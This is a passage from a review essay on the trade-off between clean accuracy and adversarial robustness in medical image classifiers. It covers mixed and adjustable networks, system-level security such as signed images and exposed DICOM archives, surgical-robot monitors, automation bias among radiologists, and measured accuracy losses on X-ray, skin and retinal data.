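In their main comparison, Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy for the network, but no single setting achieves both. Accuracy on ordinary images drops to 87.44% if the user always assumes an attack, and accuracy on attacked images drops to 11.68% if the user never does. To get both of the higher figures, the user must know which images someone has altered. Hou and Liu leave this problem to future work and suggest a detector as one solution, but an attacker could target the detector as well as the mixing network.

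Even so, the last row beats conventional adversarial training on both measures without knowledge of the attack. That advantage didn't hold on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where the larger of two adjustable networks had a robust accuracy of only 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained specifically for that budget.

A hospital might sometimes choose the setting based on where an image came from rather than what it shows. It could use the accurate setting for scans that come straight from its own machines and the robust one for discs and files from outside. This would not protect against an insider or an intruder who alters images within the hospital.

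### Robust Alignment

Other researchers are still trying to improve adversarial training itself. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first experimented on boundary samples, the training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Reducing the changes applied to these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, but its clean accuracy depended on how large the changes were. Reducing the changes to the other images made the network much less robust. Attacking boundary samples at full strength therefore seems to reduce clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

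Their method applies smaller changes to the boundary samples and adds a second condition to training. It makes two versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked versions into one image and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions. This condition lets the network's output shift gradually as the image changes, as long as the final label stays the same, whereas conventional adversarial training pushes the network to treat an image and its altered copies as identical.

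Robust Alignment improved both kinds of accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% with conventional adversarial training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. When Wang and colleagues combined their method with a stronger existing one, they got 82.76% and 51.65%. The best previous method in their comparison, by the average of the two figures, had 84.06% and 49.82%, so the combination was 1.8 points better under attack but 1.3 points worse on ordinary images. In Hou and Liu's experiments, the same type of network reached 95.09% clean accuracy with ordinary training, about 11 points more than the 83.69% with Robust Alignment.

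### The remaining loss

Mixing comes closer than any of the single networks, but it doesn't remove the trade-off either. MixedNUTS is still 3.3 points less accurate than the standard model on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 4.7 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points on CIFAR-100. The break-even condition turns these losses into attack rates. If all errors are equally harmful, a robust system is the better choice once attackers alter this share of images:

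| Dataset | Robust model alone | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.5% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Mixing lowers the break-even rate by roughly a third, which helps anyone who expects frequent attacks. Someone who thinks attackers alter one image in 10,000 still won't be persuaded, because even if an error under attack were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the lowest of these rates would fall only to about 0.05%, or one image in 2,000.

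Running two models also takes more computation. MixedNUTS needs five times as much as the standard model on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet. This matters little for a mammogram that can wait a few minutes, but more for a robot that has to react to moving tissue, unless the two models run in parallel on separate processors. The hospital or manufacturer also has to test both models, and retest the combination whenever either one changes.

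All these results come from everyday photographs and house numbers, and the mixing rule works differently in medical diagnosis. With only two classes, diseased and healthy, the probabilities add up to 1, so a margin of 0.667 requires the robust model to give its answer a probability of at least 83%. It will often be less certain about borderline patients, so the standard model will decide those cases, which are also the ones a careful attacker would choose. The mixture could therefore have high robust accuracy on average and still offer little protection to the patients most likely to be attacked.

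The rule also treats missed cancers and false alarms alike. A developer could instead require a larger margin to clear a patient than to flag one. But the developer would first have to check that a robust medical model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, as the robust photograph models are, because mixing depends on that difference.

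## The case for protecting the system around the classifier

Mixing a standard and a robust model still sacrifices some clean accuracy. A hospital could instead keep its most accurate classifier and stop attackers from reaching the images. Raff and colleagues recommend this for most organisations. They distinguish the robustness of a model from the security of the system around it, and argue that ordinary security measures can make attacks so rare that a robust model isn't worth using. In the break-even calculation, these measures lower p, the share of inputs that attackers alter. The measures also inconvenience users and create work for developers, but most don't change the classifier's answers on ordinary images.

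### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows. Evasion attacks alter an input to get a wrong answer, as adversarial examples do. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. Inversion attacks extract private training data from a model or copy the model itself. Raff and colleagues also add a grey-box attacker, who knows only some details of the system, between the white-box and black-box cases.

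| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model is an important defence against it. A solvable attack could also happen, but other tools deal with it well. Differential privacy, for example, adds randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person. An impractical attack needs so much information that few attackers would bother, and an unrealistic one is unlikely unless the victim is negligent. These ratings reflect the judgement of Raff and colleagues, not a count of incidents.

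They class altering a scan to change a cancer diagnosis as a white-box evasion attack, and therefore as impractical. They argue that anyone who could reach the scan and change it undetected could more easily change the written record. This is persuasive for an intruder who wants to harm a patient, but much less so for fraud. A dishonest dermatologist who alters photographs of moles to deceive an insurer's software doesn't need to break into anything. The dermatologist probably doesn't know the details of the insurer's model either, so this is a black-box or grey-box evasion attack, which the table lists as realistic.

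### Signed images and controlled archives

A hospital scan usually travels from the scanner to an archive, then to the classifier and the doctor. The scanner can protect each image with a digital signature, a code it computes from the image using a secret key. Any later recipient can check the code, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Raff and colleagues recommend signing each training image together with its label to prevent poisoning, and the same technique works for images awaiting diagnosis. Encrypting the connection also stops anyone on the network from reading or changing the image on the way.

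A signature is a better defence than adversarial training against an intruder who alters scans in transit or in the archive. It has no perturbation budget, so it detects a change of one brightness step as reliably as a change of a hundred. But it can't detect anything that happened before signing. If someone sticks an adversarial patch to a camera lens, the camera will sign the resulting picture as genuine, and the dishonest dermatologist's camera will do the same for a staged photograph. Legitimate software changes pixels when it compresses or converts an image. Each such program has to check the old signature and add a new one, so an attacker who controls one of these programs can sign altered images.

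Controlled access to the archive keeps most outsiders away from the images, but many archives lack it. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves identified 3,627 servers on the public internet that use DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and that anyone can reach. Only 0.14%, about five servers, used TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. Almost all (99.56%) accepted connections without checking the name the connecting machine gave. According to HIPAA Journal, 1,189 of the servers were in the United States, and such servers often act as gateways to the scanners. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* counted more than 30 similar systems in Britain in 2026.

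These figures describe only the exposed servers, and hospitals that keep their archives off the internet probably also do better on encryption. Someone who can reach a server can't necessarily alter its images. Rapid7 confirmed only that the British systems responded, and did not try to open any records. Even so, a hospital that relies on a closed network should check that it is closed. Access controls also don't prevent misuse by employees who are allowed to use the archive, or by a criminal who tricks one of them into revealing a password.

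Access to the classifier also matters, because an attacker who can send it images and see its answers can improve an attack step by step. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to register with a credit card or a cryptographic key, which makes attackers easier to trace. They also suggest retraining the model every few months, so that an attack developed on the old version may fail on the new one. In medicine, each retrained version would need testing again before doctors could rely on it.

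### Checks for altered images and second tests

Simple rules can catch some altered images that arrive with a valid signature. Software could check that a scan matches the patient's earlier scans, or that nobody has submitted the same picture before. Raff and colleagues also recommend looking for unusual user behaviour, such as a translation service customer who seems to live in France but requests many language pairs, none including French. A diagnostic software company could similarly look for a clinic that submits hundreds of nearly identical pictures of one mole. This would expose an attacker who experiments on the classifier, but not one who perfects the picture on a similar model and submits it once.

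A developer could also train a detector to recognise adversarial patterns. But attackers can target the detector and the classifier together, as they can with the mixing network of Bai and colleagues. A detector would also reject some unaltered images, and the patients in those images would have to wait for another scan or a manual reading.

A second test is harder to fool if it doesn't use the image. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to approve invoices. The attackers animated stolen photographs with deepfake software and obtained $77 million. Requiring fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have made this much harder. Similarly, an insurer could ask for a laboratory report on the tissue before paying for the removal of a suspicious mole.

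Which attack a second test stops depends on how the results are combined. Suppose that the classifier and the second test each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | To hide a disease, an attacker must fool | To fake a disease, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient as diseased if either test is positive | 99% | 81% | both tests | one test |
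| Treat the patient as diseased only if both are positive | 81% | 99% | one test | both tests |

A hospital worried about hidden cancers would choose the upper rule, while an insurer worried about invented ones would choose the lower. Both rules change the errors that ordinary patients experience, so this safeguard has a real downside, whereas a signature has almost none. Many second tests also cost money, and some, such as biopsies, have their own risks.

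### Limits and monitors for surgical robots

A robot turns a wrong output into a movement, but software can still intervene just before the motors act. The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on force, speed or position. It blocks a sudden jerk whatever the cause, but it allows a slow, gentle cut through the wrong duct. Yasar and Alemzadeh cite earlier work in which predicting the robot's next motor positions and speeds detected unsafe commands better than fixed checks on the motors' turning force.

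Their experiments show why a single limit for a whole task isn't enough. They introduced 651 faults into a simulated robot that was moving a block, gradually changing the angle of its gripper and the position of its instruments. In 498 cases, the robot dropped the block or failed to release it at the end. The robot should open its gripper only over the target, so a monitor has to know which part of the task is under way.

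The monitor that Yasar and Alemzadeh built therefore works in two steps. A neural network first reads the positions and angles of the instruments and identifies the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue. The system then passes the same data to another network, trained on the errors typical of that gesture, which labels the movement as safe or unsafe. They tested it on the simulated block task and on recordings of surgeons suturing on a practice model:

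| | Moving a block | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures identified correctly | 95% | 84% |
| Unsafe movements detected, given the correct gesture | 62% | 76% |
| Safe movements wrongly flagged, given the correct gesture | 13% | 27% |
| F1 score of the whole monitor | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average delay after the error began | 1.693 seconds | 0.057 seconds |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe movements that the monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A monitor that detects only 62% of unsafe movements cannot score above 0.77, so the 0.88 probably also counts safe movements that the monitor recognised correctly. The detection rates are the better guide, and they show that the monitor misses between a quarter and two fifths of unsafe movements. It also gives too many false alarms to be used to stop a robot automatically. Making it less sensitive would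 reduce the false alarms, but it would then miss more unsafe movements.

The delays varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of about one second for suturing and almost six seconds for the block task. The monitor raised the alarm before the error in 44% of suturing cases and 28% of block-task cases, and in the rest it could at best limit the damage.

Adversarial examples can also fool a learned monitor. Yasar and Alemzadeh acknowledge this risk but left testing their monitor for it to future work. Unlike a camera-based monitor, theirs reads only movement data, so altering the camera images doesn't automatically mislead it. But if an altered image makes a robot mistake the bile duct for the artery, the robot may cut the duct with a normal movement, and the movement data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

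### Human review

A doctor who can overrule the software could in principle catch any of these attacks, even one that gets past every other safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, makes this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

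Wrong suggestions can mislead surgeons too. Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with marks that supposedly came from an AI and suggested where to cut. *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), STITCHES's newsletter summary of the experiment, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. These percentages fit a total of 160 correct suggestions, of which the surgeons accepted 123. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons.

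That comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons, because the two kinds of mistake differ in severity. They prevented 28 wrong cuts but rejected 37 good suggestions, and rejecting a good suggestion may only lose some time. Some surgeons might also have chosen the same wrong place without any advice. A still image gives a surgeon much less information than a live operation, in which they can move the camera and pull on the tissue. The experiment doesn't show how often surgeons would accept a bad suggestion in practice, but it gives hospitals little reason to assume that surgeons would usually notice one.

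The evidence from mammography is stronger because it includes real errors by a commercial program. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also paused on slightly fewer points per second in these images.

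False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the healthy women, whom six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI but only two with it. The program had scored its marks at only 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The sample was small, everyone read without AI first, and, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the readers had little experience with AI. Still, the result weakens the case for human review as a defence, because an attacker who hides a cancer from the software produces the kind of error that these readers were worst at catching.

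Another team imitated an attacker more directly by changing the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases, with rates of 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced. The overall rate fell to 17.8% when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. Heatmaps would probably help less in a real attack on the image, because altering the image could distort the heatmap too. The researchers changed only the ratings, so their heatmaps could still point to the right place.

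The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In one that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built their trust. Very experienced readers then rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much milder effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice overturned a correct earlier estimate at a rate of only 7%, and AI support improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger but not more frequent. The 7% counts only cases where the expert was right at first, so it isn't directly comparable with the acceptance rates in the other studies.

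Doctors can still benefit from AI, which improved cancer detection in the Swedish trial, but their review adds only limited support to the case for an accurate model. If doctors catch the same share of all errors, review reduces the harm from ordinary errors and attacks by the same proportion, and the break-even attack rate does not change. Review favours the accurate model only if doctors catch a larger share of the errors that attackers cause. They will probably catch a smaller share, since Finlayson and colleagues found that networks were more confident under attack than on ordinary images.

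Hospitals can make review more effective. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists read each image and record their impression before they see the AI's answer, although this would take up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local images. These tests would show whether an update had made the program less accurate, but they would not detect an attack on individual patients' images, because the test images would be unaltered.

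### Closed networks, outside images and remote surgery

Protecting the system works best when a hospital makes its own images and keeps them on a closed network. An outsider then has to break in before altering an image, and digital signatures would expose the change. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model could still be useful after a break-in, but only as a second line of defence. It makes sense for such a hospital to encrypt its archive before giving up any clean accuracy.

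The case for protecting the surrounding system is much weaker when the person who supplies the image has a reason to cheat. Encryption and signatures protect an image from third parties, so they can't stop a clinic from altering its own patients' photographs before sending them to an insurer, or stop employees who hold the keys. Second tests and audits still help, but a robust classifier adds protection here that the other safeguards lack.

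Robust machine learning may also be needed when customers run the model on their own computers. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found the list of text strings that it treated as signs of harmless software. Adding those strings to malicious files made the program accept the files. Because anyone could buy the program and study it at home, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences. A diagnostic program installed in thousands of clinics would be similarly exposed.

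Remote surgery can also expose the connection between surgeon and robot to attack. Jacobs (2026) notes in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that surgeons have already used robots to operate on the prostates of patients in other countries. If their commands and the camera images cross networks that no hospital controls, encryption and signatures can stop an attacker from changing them unnoticed, but not from delaying or blocking them. Yasar and Alemzadeh list such delays and losses among the faults that can lead to unintended movements or an unresponsive robot. A robust classifier wouldn't help either, since the images that arrive are unaltered. The robot can stop when the connection fails, but the patient then needs a surgical team in the room that can finish the operation by hand.

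## How much accuracy robust training costs on medical images

An insurer or a software company may still want a robust classifier where other safeguards fall short. Whether it is worth having depends largely on how much clean accuracy it loses. Researchers have measured this loss mostly on everyday photographs. The few measurements on medical images range from no detectable loss to more than 30 percentage points.

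### Robust models and matched standard models

Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have given. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. Without the ordinary model's accuracy, readers can't tell whether robust training lowered clean accuracy by 2 points, which a company might accept, or 10, which might make the model unusable. Bunzel doesn't suspect bad faith, since researchers tend to compare new robust models with earlier robust ones and often use network designs that have no published results from ordinary training.

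To measure the hidden loss of clean accuracy, Bunzel took 186 robust models from RobustBench and looked up the clean accuracy of standard networks with the same design, or a similar one where necessary. The last column of the table below applies the break-even condition to the averages, assuming that all errors are equally harmful and that the standard network fails under every attack.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Break-even attack rate |
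|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 for the whole image | 20 | 3.50 points | 76.4% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 7.59 points | 53.4% | 12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.52 points | 46.7% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 17.47 points | 32.1% | 35% |

The budget in the first row limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and allows a weaker attack than the budgets in the other rows.

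About half of the comparisons use similar but not identical designs. When only identical designs are compared, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ImageNet figure stays the same because all 30 networks there had an exact match. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because Bunzel took many of the ImageNet baselines from original training recipes, although improved recipes exist. Also, about a quarter of the CIFAR models at 8/255 had extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy.

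On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 points worse than the best standard model of any design. MixedNUTS came closest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a gap of 4.3 points. Robust models' average clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

### Losses on X-rays, skin images and retinal scans

*VanillaBench* contains no medical images, but *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) says that robust training usually lowers clean performance on them too. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues measured this loss on four networks with 8 to 50 layers in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022). The networks had to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin, and three eye diseases in cross-sectional scans of the retina.

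| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 96.9–97.5% | 84.9–94.0% | 3.4–12.5 points |
| Skin photographs | 95.0–95.5% | 88.0–89.6% | 5.5–7.4 points |
| Retinal scans | 95.0–95.5% | 62.8–88.7% | 6.5–32.3 points |

The loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on the network. On the retinal scans, the 50-layer network lost 6.5 points and the 32-layer network lost 32.3. A developer would try several networks and keep the best. On the three tasks, the best robust network was about 3.5, 6 and 7 points less accurate than the best of the four standard networks. Under a twenty-step attack, these three robust networks were still 68% to 82% accurate.

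The retinal figures are less reliable than the others. The four standard networks have the same published accuracies on retinal scans as on skin photographs, probably because of a copying error. A fifth standard network reached 96.3% on the scans, so the true figures for the other four are probably also in the mid-90s. The budgets are uncertain too, because the paper gives 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255 for training but lists its results under 10, 1 and 4.

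The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* made a similar comparison at 8/255. On retinal photographs with two classes, clean accuracy fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, or to 62.1% with TRADES. On skin images, it fell from 64.9% to 61.2% with two classes and from 60.0% to 52.0% with three. One training method, HAT, raised two-class accuracy on skin images to 68.6%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 22.3%, compared with 34.8% for conventional adversarial training. All these networks had low clean accuracy even without robust training. The retinal test set had only 240 photographs, so each one counts for 0.4 percentage points.

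### Separate normalisation layers

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, got a more hopeful result by giving altered images their own normalisation layers, much as *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* did for its zero-robustness setting. The network had two sets of these layers, γ for ordinary images and γ′ for altered ones. Each set could fit the signals from its own kind of image, while all the other parameters θ stayed common to both. Training then minimises the average of

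L(θ, γ, x, y) + max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, γ′, x′, y)

The altered images still influence θ, but they no longer distort the layers that ordinary images pass through. Han and colleagues also found that, with only one set, about the first 65% of the adversarially trained network's layers carried much the same information, as if the network were shallower. With two sets, the network again used its full depth for ordinary images.

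Han and colleagues tested the method on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from CT scans of the lungs, with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With one set of layers, adversarial training lowered the AUC significantly on the knee and lung images and less on the X-rays. With two sets, they found no significant difference from ordinary training in AUC, sensitivity or specificity.

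The result held up fairly well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, where the robust network came close to the standard one but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue. The original X-ray test was less demanding because it used only 202 scans, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 tries. If 50 of those patients had a given disease, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of several points.

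A more basic problem is that a hospital would have to choose between the two sets for each image without knowing whether anyone had altered it. The network's accuracy on ordinary images comes from γ, while Han and colleagues attribute its resistance to attack to γ′. Hou and Liu left the same problem open for their adjustable network. Some of Han's team later tried two sets on microscope slides of kidney tumours. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.960 for ordinary training, 0.954 for adversarial training and 0.946 for adversarial training with two sets. The second set added no robustness, and they concluded that both defences require precise knowledge of the attack.

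Adversarial training had another benefit in the study by Han and colleagues. Six radiologists rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, for 100 images of each type. They used a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set | Adversarial training, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
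| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Even the best average scores were below 3, the score for a definite but partial match. Better maps might still prevent some errors, since in Pesapane's mammography experiment heatmaps halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. Han and colleagues leave open whether their maps would improve diagnosis.

### A CT test object and misleading captions

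Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found that robust training caused no significant loss of accuracy in a network used to assess the quality of CT scans. Such a network can help a hospital find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images. This one detects and locates cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide in scans of a plastic test object. Training it on equal parts ordinary and altered images cut the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, from 52% to 7%.

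However, plastic has none of the anatomical variation that makes real scans hard to read. The team also tested only this attack and a single-step one, and single-step attacks tend to make models look more robust than they are.

In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, false text such as a wrong caption printed on a scan or a wrong answer suggested in the question. They gave two medical vision-language models extra training to resist such text, using 17,200 examples, all based on X-rays of possible bone fractures. Afterwards, the smaller model scored higher on eight of ten standard tests and less than half a point lower on the other two. The larger model's biggest drop was 1.8 points.

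The protection was uneven. When the question included a wrong caption, the larger model's accuracy at classifying images rose from 8.2% to 51.0%. When the caption was printed on the image, it rose only from 3.5% to 16.2%, far below the 41.7% expected from guessing. When the question suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 63.5%.

This training probably reduced accuracy so little because a model that ignores a false caption can still use all the information in the scan. The result is encouraging for defenses against misleading text, but it is weak evidence about defenses against changes to pixels.

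### Why the results differ

The studies of pixel changes used different images, budgets and measures. For comparison, the table gives AUC in points out of 100.

| Study | Images | Budget | Measure | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | X-rays, skin, retinal scans | 1/255 to 10/255 | Accuracy | −3.4 to −32.3 |
| *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* | Skin, retinal photographs | 8/255 | Accuracy | −3.3 to −12.5 |
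| The same survey | Chest X-rays | 8/255 | AUC | +0.4 |
| The same survey | Chest X-rays | 4/255 | AUC | +2.6 |
| Han and colleagues, two sets of layers | X-rays, knee MRI, lung CT | 1.3/255 | AUC | Not significant |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Kidney tumour slides | 0.4/255 | AUC | −0.6 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Stomach tumour slides | 0.4/255 | AUC | −2.8 |
| Balli and colleagues | CT test object | Various | AUC for finding and locating | Not significant |

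Small limits on how much an attack can change each pixel explain part of the pattern, because a network trained to ignore only tiny changes can still use more of the information in the image. The limit for the tumour slides was less than half a brightness step, so saving an altered slide as an ordinary image file would round most of the change away. In the survey's X-ray test, training with a limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255 raised the AUC on ordinary images from 71.4 to 73.6 but lowered it under the strongest attack from 35.5 to 30.4.

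The amount of training data also matters, but its effect differs between studies. Han and colleagues saw the accuracy loss shrink on their largest dataset, whereas Tsipras and colleagues saw it appear as the training set grew. The survey's X-ray network, trained on only 8,000 images, fits the second pattern, and the altered copies may have helped by adding variety. For three conditions in Han and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in X-rays hardly improved the adversarially trained network with one set of layers, while the network with two sets kept improving.

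Robust training seems to reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. The loss on stomach tumours was over four times that on kidney tumours at the same budget, although the stomach network was also trained on far fewer patients (191 compared with 897). *VanillaBench* reports a similar pattern, with an average loss more than twice as large for 100 classes as for ten.

Sometimes robust training leaves clean accuracy unchanged but adds little robustness. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* tested attacks that add the same pattern to every image. Retraining against such patterns did not change clean accuracy, but it barely helped on skin images. On chest X-rays, the share of images that fooled the network fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, and the network then labelled most of the attacked images normal. The survey's X-ray network had an AUC of only 35.5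 at 8/255, so it usually ranked healthy patients above diseased ones. A report of "no loss" is therefore of little use unless the network also withstands a strong attack.

Some networks resist weak attacks without any robust training. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a simple five-layer network on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 88.4% under a weak attack that reduced the 50-layer network's accuracy to 0.8%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, matched a conventional one on unaltered kidney slides. Under their strongest attack with invisible changes, the transformer's AUC was 0.827 and the conventional network's was 0.429. Much larger changes defeated both. Choosing such a network sacrifices almost no clean accuracy, so it makes sense even for a hospital that considers attacks very unlikely.

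### How AUC can hide a loss of sensitivity

Most of the studies that found little or no loss measured AUC, which depends only on the order of the patients' scores. In practice, a hospital picks a cut-off and flags everyone above it. Suppose that three networks score the same four diseased and five healthy patients, and that the cut-off is 0.5:

| Network | Scores of diseased patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
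|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90 | 75% | 100% |
| Robust A | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust B | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 100% |

There are 20 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and each network ranks 18 of the pairs correctly, so all three have an AUC of 0.90. But both robust networks miss one more diseased patient than the standard network. Robust A ranks the patients in the same order as the standard network but gives lower scores, which is plausible because robust models tend to be less confident. Lowering its cut-off to 0.42 finds the extra missed patient. Lowering Robust B's cut-off to 0.40 would also find a third diseased patient, but it would cause a false alarm for the healthy patient with a score of 0.45.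 At a cut-off of 0.35, Robust B would find all four diseased patients, still with one false alarm, which is why its AUC is no lower, but this doesn't help a screening programme that can't accept the false alarms.

Han and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each network, so their comparison accounts for the problem with Robust A. But their rule for choosing the cut-off gave sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas the Swedish screening trial had a specificity of 98.5%. A network can lose sensitivity at that specificity without losing it at others. Mouton and colleagues saw the same overall trends with AUC as with balanced accuracy, so AUC isn't always misleading. Even so, a manufacturer should compare the two networks' sensitivity at the specificity it intends to use.

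### Uneven losses and rare diseases

An average can also hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured the effect of adversarial training on each class of CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each. The standard network got every attacked image wrong, so we can work out a break-even attack rate for each class, again with equal costs:

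| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 5% |

The cat class lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that ordinary training also leaves gaps between classes, and that adversarial training tends to widen them. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several training methods meant to reduce these gaps.

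Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes whose scores follow bell curves. One curve is wider, which makes its class harder to classify. They prove that, in this setting, robust training leaves the scores unchanged and only moves the cut-off towards the harder class.

As a medical example, suppose that healthy patients' scores average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Diseased patients' scores average +2, with a larger standard deviation of 2 because the disease varies in appearance. The two groups are equally large, and an attacker can shift any score by 1. The cut-off that minimises errors is −0.34 without an attack and 0.24 with one.

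| | Standard cut-off (−0.34) | Robust cut-off (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Sensitivity | 87.9% | 81.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity under attack | 74.9% | 64.9% |
| Specificity under attack | 74.5% | 89.2% |

The robust cut-off lowers sensitivity by almost 7 points without changing the AUC. It misses more diseased patients even under attack, and its whole advantage comes from classifying more healthy patients correctly. If healthy patients were the more varied group, the effect would be reversed.

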